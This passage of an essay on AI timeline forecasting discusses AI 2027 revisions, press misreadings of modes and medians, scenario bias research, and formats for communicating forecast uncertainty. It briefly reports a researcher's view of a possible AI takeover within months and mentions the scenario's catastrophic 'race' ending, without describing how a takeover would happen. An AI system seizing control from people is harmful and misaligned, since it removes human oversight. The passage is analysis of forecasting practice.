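After weighing these results, all the authors now think the SAR will probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo's August model gave even odds of its arrival by the end of 2028, so his median moved at least a year earlier in under three months. The authors put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35–65%. If that range reflects disagreement among them, some have a TED-AI median in 2027 and others in 2028 or later.

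These figures do not continue the AC series from April and August. A SAR in 2027 implies an AC by then, but the November headline gives no separate date for the AC. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies do pause, the forecast's condition will not be met, and the absence of a SAR in 2027 would not count against the forecast.

### Responses to the November forecast

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, agreed with the direction of the change but not its full size. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and said he would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. By his account, others had gone further than he did, with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano seeing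 a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expecting superintelligence by 2030.

Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first, but became less comfortable with the conclusions people drew from them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the report is evidence only about automating AI research. People with long timelines often accept that AI research will be automated, but doubt that an AI researcher could quickly become expert at everything else, because other fields lack the data or have goals that are hard to check. This objection applies to the 35–65% estimate for TED-AI, which depends on a quick step from SAR to TED-AI, but not to the SAR date.

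Tadepalli also suspects that more computing power for experiments drove much of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as a major cause, but that does not cover the compute used for experiments. If he is right, AI's share of the acceleration is below 80% and the estimate of 1.7 is too high.

In *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026), a researcher at Forethought, considers the findings strong evidence that full automation of AI research is near, and moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating until it produced superintelligence. The second conclusion depends on a feedback loop in which better AIs do more research, which in turn produces better AIs. In an earlier version of the argument, Davidson reasoned that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of progress without running short of computing power, which rules out the strictest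 views about bottlenecks but not a later shortage. Whether it rules out even those views is less clear if experimental compute grew as much as Tadepalli suspects, because the company would have been easing the bottleneck by adding compute.

Davidson also points out that if AI supplied less of the extra research effort than METR thinks, the acceleration must mean that each unit of effort produced more progress than he had assumed. That would strengthen another part of the loop.

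Mowshowitz also thought that forecasters who needed METR to confirm faster progress inside Anthropic and OpenAI should have revised their estimates long before, since the companies had been describing it for months. The group's record partly supports him. Kokotajlo had said in advance which way he expected to revise his estimate, and in April the group gave little weight to company researchers who predicted earlier dates, though its own estimates are now much closer to theirs. But METR had access to internal data that outsiders lacked, and the companies have an interest in making their progress sound fast.

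## How readers understand a modal scenario and a median

In January 2026, the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post, Inc and the Daily Mirror reported that the AI 2027 team had pushed back its forecast. At least three of them compared 2027, the year in the scenario's title, with 2034, which implied a delay of seven years. Over the same period, Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years.

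### What the newspapers compared

The Irish Examiner also ran the Guardian's story, under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. Readers learned that the team had named 2027 as the year of fully autonomous coding but now expected it in the early 2030s, and that its new date for superintelligence was 2034. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* gave much the same dates. It also mentioned a delay of about three years and Kokotajlo's own estimate of "around 2030", without explaining how these fitted with 2034.

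Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, wrote in Inc that Kokotajlo had "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, this happens only in the "race" ending, and not until 2030.

The AI Futures Project responded with three complaints:

| What the group said was wrong | Outlets it named |
|---|---|
| Implying that the authors had been confident of a milestone in 2027 | Guardian, Inc, Daily Mirror |
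| Comparing the old modal year with the new model's median-parameter run | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |
| Taking the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's view, when they came from Lifland's inputs | Guardian, Independent, Washington Post, Daily Mirror |

The Washington Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on X.

The first complaint is weak against the Guardian, at least in the Irish Examiner's version of the article, which calls 2027 a "most likely" guess and mentions that some of the team had longer timelines. The other two complaints are stronger. The group could have added Inc to both rows, since Sheridan attributes the 2034 date to Kokotajlo.

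The seven-year gap breaks down as follows, if a bare year means the middle of that year, as it does in the group's own chart:

| Step | Dates | Shift |
|---|---|---|
| From Kokotajlo's most likely year for AGI in April 2025 to his median at the time | 2027 to 2028 | 1 year |
| From that median to his median in January 2026 | 2028 to December 2030 | 2.5 years |
| From his AGI median to the model's date for superintelligence with Lifland's inputs | December 2030 to 2034 | 3.5 years |

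Only the middle row shows a change of mind. The difference between modes is even smaller. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's curve peaked in 2028, one year later than before. Lifland's AGI median moved three and a half years later, from 2031 to January 2035.

A like-for-like comparison can show a large change. With Lifland's inputs, the median-parameter date for the Superhuman Coder moved by almost five years. A reporter could fairly have used that figure to measure how much the model had changed.

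The mistake continued after it was corrected. In October 2026, Voss (2026) wrote in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, on the site Auton AI News, that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Voss presented an old mode as a median, a forecast for superintelligence as one for AGI, and a run with Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's opinion. By then the group had published two updates with earlier dates.

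### How far the authors were responsible

The authors accept part of the blame. They called the comparison of a mode with a median "wrong, but tricky" because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. The old medians were in a footnote and in a launch post, which Astral Codex Ten subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". But a note in the top-left corner of the model's website explained that the dates shown used Lifland's inputs, and the journalists seem to have missed it.

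People had been reading 2027 as the forecast since the scenario came out. In May 2025 Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo for the New York Times podcast Interesting Times. Douthat's introduction was fairly careful, saying that the forecast "suggests" some kind of machine god "may be with us" by 2027, but the interview's heading was "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

The AI Futures Project wrote to the contact address of each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any errors. A reader who had experience with a similar case advised contacting the reporters and their editors directly.

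Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, does not think better labels would have helped. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, he argues that American policy and much of the economy now rest on an idea that never had sound analysis behind it. He reports that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, felt misled. Vice President JD Vance also read the AI 2027 scenario, according to Axios.

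When the scenario came out, Marcus wrote that there was "some very small probability" of events going exactly as it described. Its authors would agree, but they disagree with him about when AGI will arrive. Marcus later wrote that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term, and that even Kokotajlo thought it probably wouldn't come this decade. The remark about Kokotajlo is roughly right for someone with a median around 2030, but a reader would not guess from it that in early 2026 he still gave a 28% chance of AGI before that term ended.

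Others wanted the group to rename the scenario because many people will remember only the title. Kokotajlo shared the worry but thought that renaming it would have serious drawbacks and would only repeat what the team had said from the start. He said they might have to do it anyway.

### The repairs

Kokotajlo and colleagues first tried to fix the problem on 22 November 2025, about six weeks before the January stories, when they added the front-page note about their modal year and later medians, with a link to a tutorial on right-skewed histograms. The note may have partly worked, since the Guardian and the Independent both described 2027 as "most likely", which is the note's explanation of "modal". Neither gave the old medians, which the note does not state.

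After the stories, the group made Kokotajlo's inputs the website's default. This removes one source of confusion, though visitors still see one member's run first. The group also published a table with separate columns for the modal year, the median and the median-parameter run. The table is the most thorough of the fixes, but few readers of the newspaper stories probably found it.

The group's later posts differ in how much they state up front. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project opened its update by naming the person, the milestone and the statistic, with the old date beside the new one. In November, Lifland and colleagues put a bare year back in the title, which ends *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, and gave the conditions and probabilities in the text. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so that year is closer to their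 central estimate than the scenario's date was when they published the scenario. However, "after all" encourages readers to see the scenario as a prediction that is coming true, a reading the authors had spent a year trying to correct.

### Why a story makes its date seem likelier

Lifland told AXRP that a scenario "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to read it to the end. Psychologists have found that when a scenario feels real, people can misjudge how probable it is.

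Extra detail cannot make a prediction more likely, but Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge as if it could. In their best-known experiment, they described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate concerned with social justice, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. About 85% chose the second.

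They also tested forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, many of whom used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance of an outcome, and another estimated the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. Students answered a similar question about a flood. The figures are geometric means:

| Respondents | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
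|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations in 1983: 0.14% | The Soviet Union invades Poland, and the two countries suspend relations: 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% in 1983: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |
| 245 students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people in 1983: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |

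Adding the invasion of Poland more than tripled the estimate because it gave the forecasters a reason for the break in relations. Tversky and Kahneman suspected that the effect was smaller in the oil question because people already think of high prices when they imagine a large fall in consumption.

One objection to the Linda experiment is that people who see both options may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. That misreading doesn't explain the forecasters' answers, because each forecaster saw only one version. Newspaper readers also see only one version. Someone who reads *AI 2027*, for example, does not usually make a separate estimate of the chance of AGI by the end of 2027, apart from the story.

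Merely imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978) that people tended to think the candidate they had imagined winning was more likely to win.

In *Scenarios as Channels of Forecast Advice* (2013), Önkal, Sayım and Gönül gave participants past data and a model's forecast, along with a best-case scenario, a worst-case scenario, both or neither, and asked for their own predictions. *When Providing Optimistic and Pessimistic Scenarios Can Be Detrimental* (2019), by Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, reported a later experiment on product demand in which showing both scenarios could make forecasts and production decisions worse. Participants tended to rely on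 whichever scenario agreed with the latest data and to discount the other. If readers of AI forecasts do the same, they will believe a fast scenario after an impressive model release and a slow one after a disappointing release.

Lifland said *AI 2027* has two endings partly because the authors worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. But the endings branch late in 2027, after AI has already automated coding and research, so they show uncertainty about whether humanity survives and almost none about when the danger arrives.

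These experiments suggest that a detailed causal story about AI probably makes its date seem more likely than the date alone would, but they do not show by how much. The forecasters' estimates were all below 1%, and a probability that small can easily triple, but tripling Kokotajlo's 40% for AGI by the end of 2027 would put it above 100%. The experiments also used single sentences about the following year, and none of them concerned AI.

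A higher estimate could also be a better one. A reader who raised their estimate of the chance of AGI by 2027 from 1% to 15% after reading the scenario would end up closer to its lead author's view. A simple, direct test would be to give randomly chosen readers the scenario, the authors' medians or both, and ask each group for the chance of AGI by several dates.

### Ord's case against single numbers

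Publishing the median without a story would avoid this inflation, but Toby Ord argues that any single number misleads. His example is Kokotajlo's forecast in early 2026, which had a median about four years away. Ord thinks almost everyone would hear "4 years" as roughly "between 3 and 5 years", but Kokotajlo's 80% interval ran from about one year to about 25. Ord suggests that a policymaker who understood the full distribution would sum it up as having no idea when the event will happen. He admits that this summary understates the information in the forecast but prefers it to "4 years".

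He also observes that academics may hope people will read a named year as a median, but most treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that nothing has happened. He expects some of these complaints in 2027, because so many outlets reported the scenario as a sharp prediction.

By this standard, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster who names a median has a 50% chance of facing complaints. The chance is higher for a forecaster who names a mode earlier than their median, as Kokotajlo did with 2027.

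Naming a later year would not help much. People can fairly complain that a forecast was wrong only after roughly its 90th percentile year, but anyone preparing for AGI needs a year nearer the 10th percentile. A single year cannot serve both purposes when those dates are more than twenty years apart, as Kokotajlo's were in early 2026.

Ord gives no survey evidence for how people interpret a year, but the January coverage fits his description. When a median moved within a very wide interval, reporters treated it as a withdrawn prediction. Ord also suspects that much of the disagreement about timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar probability curves. For example, one person might stress that AI could transform the world within a few years and another that 10 to 20 years is more likely, though both statements are true of Ord's own forecast.

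### Can most people use a distribution?

Nick Laing, who had questioned the choice of 2027, liked Ord's argument but doubted it would work on his friends. He said he would need "an hour and a large napkin" to explain a distribution to them. He had tried telling people that AGI could well come between 2030 and 2040, and they seemed to find this vague and unhelpful.

Research on weather forecasts suggests that people can use more information than Laing fears, if they get it in words and numbers. In *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions* (2012), Joslyn and LeClerc had participants decide when to salt roads against ice. Participants who received a predicted temperature and the probability of freezing made better decisions than those who received only the temperature, and they kept more trust in the forecast when it was wrong.

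Forecast intervals are easier to misread when shown as graphs. Savelli and Joslyn (2013), in *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non-Expert Users*, showed people 80% intervals for the next day's temperatures. When the intervals were shown as a picture, about a third of participants mistook them for the range between the day's high and the night's low. A reader of an AI chart could similarly mistake an interval from 2027 to 2050 for the period over which AGI will gradually arrive.

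Forecasters may also fear that admitting uncertainty will make them less credible, as Lifland did when he considered stronger caveats. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this with 5,780 people in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020), partly through a live article on the BBC News website. Numerical ranges reduced trust only slightly, and vague verbal statements reduced it more. But the ranges were narrow and concerned current facts, such as unemployment figures, so an interval of several decades might reduce trust more. The comparison with weather forecasts is also too favorable, because people check those forecasts against the weather every day and have no such practice with AGI dates.

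### Comparing the formats

Ord and his readers discussed several ways to report a timeline briefly. Here they are with Kokotajlo's AGI forecast from early 2026, using rounded or interpolated figures where he did not publish the exact one:

| Format | Kokotajlo's forecast | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | 2028 | He thought arrival by then was unlikely |
| Median | December 2030 | Gives no idea of the spread |
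| Three percentiles | 25% by 2028, 50% by the end of 2030, 75% by 2036 | Hides the last quarter, which runs past 2050 |
| Ord's sentence | Can't rule it out before 2030, probably before 2040 | The words cover a wide range of probabilities |
| Presidential terms | 28% in this term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after, 24% later | Readers may remember only the likeliest term |

Linch proposed the three percentiles, noting that American colleges already publish the 25th and 75th percentiles of their students' test scores and that teenagers and parents cope with them. Laing replied that three numbers would confuse over 90% of people more than two would. The middle half of the curve has the clear advantage of being narrower than the 80% interval, which can be so wide that it seems absurd. Another reader of Ord's essay noted that Kokotajlo's 80% interval for superintelligence ran from 2027 to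 2195 and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. Most people would conclude from those dates that the forecasters knew nothing, though both considered the next decade far more likely than any later one.

Ord's sentence is the easiest to say aloud. He offered it as a summary of what leading forecasters think, and it is loose enough to fit many of them. The phrase "can't rule out" makes Kokotajlo's chance of about 40% before 2030 sound remote. Ord put the chance of transformative AI before 2030 below 20% and his median at 2038, so "probably before 2040" means a chance barely above 50% for him and about 80% for Kokotajlo.

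People also disagree about what words for probability mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, found that readers interpreted "very likely" and "very unlikely" as much closer to even odds than the panel intended, and that printing the number beside the word helped. Kokotajlo's sentence could just as simply say "a 40% chance before 2030 and an 80% chance before 2040".

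The breakdown by presidential term suits policymakers best, because each term corresponds to a government that would have to act. Ord uses it to show that planning only for the most likely term would miss the chance to hedge against an early arrival or benefit from a late one. The breakdown means little outside the United States, and reporters can still reduce it to the most likely term. A headline could read "AGI most likely under the next president", although Kokotajlo saw a 65% chance that it would come at some other time.

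Forecasters may be clearer if they count cases instead of giving percentages, whether they report a modal scenario or a median. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. When the questions asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, 25% made the same mistake.

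### How central banks handle the same problem

The Bank of England began publishing its inflation forecast as a fan chart in 1996. The darkest band contains the modal path of inflation, and paler bands on either side extend the fan to cover 90% of outcomes. In later captions, the Bank asks readers to imagine the same economic circumstances on 100 occasions and explains that inflation would be in the darkest band on only 30 of them.

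The fan can be lopsided because the Bank draws it from a two-piece normal distribution, which joins the halves of two bell curves of different widths at the mode. Suppose the mode is 2%, with a standard deviation of 1 point on the lower side and 2 points on the upper side. The chance of inflation below the mode is 1/(1 + 2), or a third. The median is 2.6% and the mean is 2.8%. A journalist who writes "the Bank expects 2%" reports the mode correctly but omits that inflation is twice as likely to be above 2% as below it.

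The fan chart shows some of the uncertainty along with the central projection, but readers can still ignore it. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting after inflation passed 11% in 2022. In *Forecasting for Monetary Policy Making and Communication at the Bank of England* (2024), he concluded that the fan charts had weak conceptual foundations and received little attention from the public, and he recommended dropping them. He wanted the Bank to put less emphasis on its central forecast and publish alternative scenarios to show how it would respond if an important assumption failed.

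Bernanke's scenarios are less prone to the dangers of storytelling than *AI 2027*. Each changes one or two assumptions, such as how quickly wage growth slows, and appears beside a central forecast, so it is hard to mistake one scenario for the whole view. The format doesn't include the probability of each scenario, so a reader who sees a baseline and two alternatives may assume that the three are equally likely, or that nothing else can happen. An AI group could borrow the design by publishing its median with two short scenarios, one for faster progress and one for slower, but it would have to add the probabilities itself.

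The Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* has summarised forecasts from up to 19 policymakers. Each policymaker gave the outcome they considered most likely for growth, unemployment, inflation and interest rates, assuming the monetary policy they thought appropriate. The Fed then published the median of these answers, the full range, and a narrower range that excluded the three highest and three lowest. For interest rates, it also plotted each projection as a dot.

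The dots show how much policymakers disagree, but the published figure is a median of modes, which need not be the median of anyone's forecast. The difference is usually small for inflation a year ahead but could be large for AI. If three people all held the lognormal forecast, their Fed-style median would be 2027, even though each saw only an 18% chance of arrival by the end of that year. The policymakers' assumptions about policy also differ, as the AI Futures Project's assumptions about slowdowns did before August 2026. The median interest rate and the median inflation rate may also come from different people, so together they need not describe a future that any policymaker expects.

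The Fed showed uncertainty by drawing bands around the medians, based on the errors forecasters had made over the previous 20 years. It also reported whether the policymakers saw more risk on one side. AI forecasters can report this too, but they cannot base bands on past errors because they have no comparable record for AGI. Their intervals depend on judgement, and readers cannot independently check whether the width is right.

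### What has to accompany the date

A modal scenario explains well how AGI could arrive and what would have to go wrong on the way, and readers can dispute any step they find implausible. But the scenario doesn't show clearly how likely its date is, and every later revision makes it look like a failed prediction. A median gives readers a number they can compare with other people's medians and with the same forecaster's earlier ones. However, it doesn't include the forecaster's reasons or show the spread of possible dates, and people take it as a deadline.

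A modal scenario and a median both need a named forecaster, a defined milestone, the date of the forecast and any conditions, such as no deliberate slowdown. A scenario also needs, on the same page as its title, each author's median and the probability that the milestone arrives by the date in the story. For *AI 2027*, two sentences would have covered the numbers: "Daniel Kokotajlo gives AGI about a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance by some time in 2028. Eli Lifland's 50% date is 2031."

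A median should be reported with the probabilities for at least one earlier date and one later date. In early 2026, for example, Kokotajlo could have reported even odds of AGI by December 2030, a 28% chance before January 2029 and a 24% chance after January 2037. A forecaster who revises a median should give the old one in the same sentence. The phrase "up from 2028 last April" would have given newspapers the right year for calculating the change.
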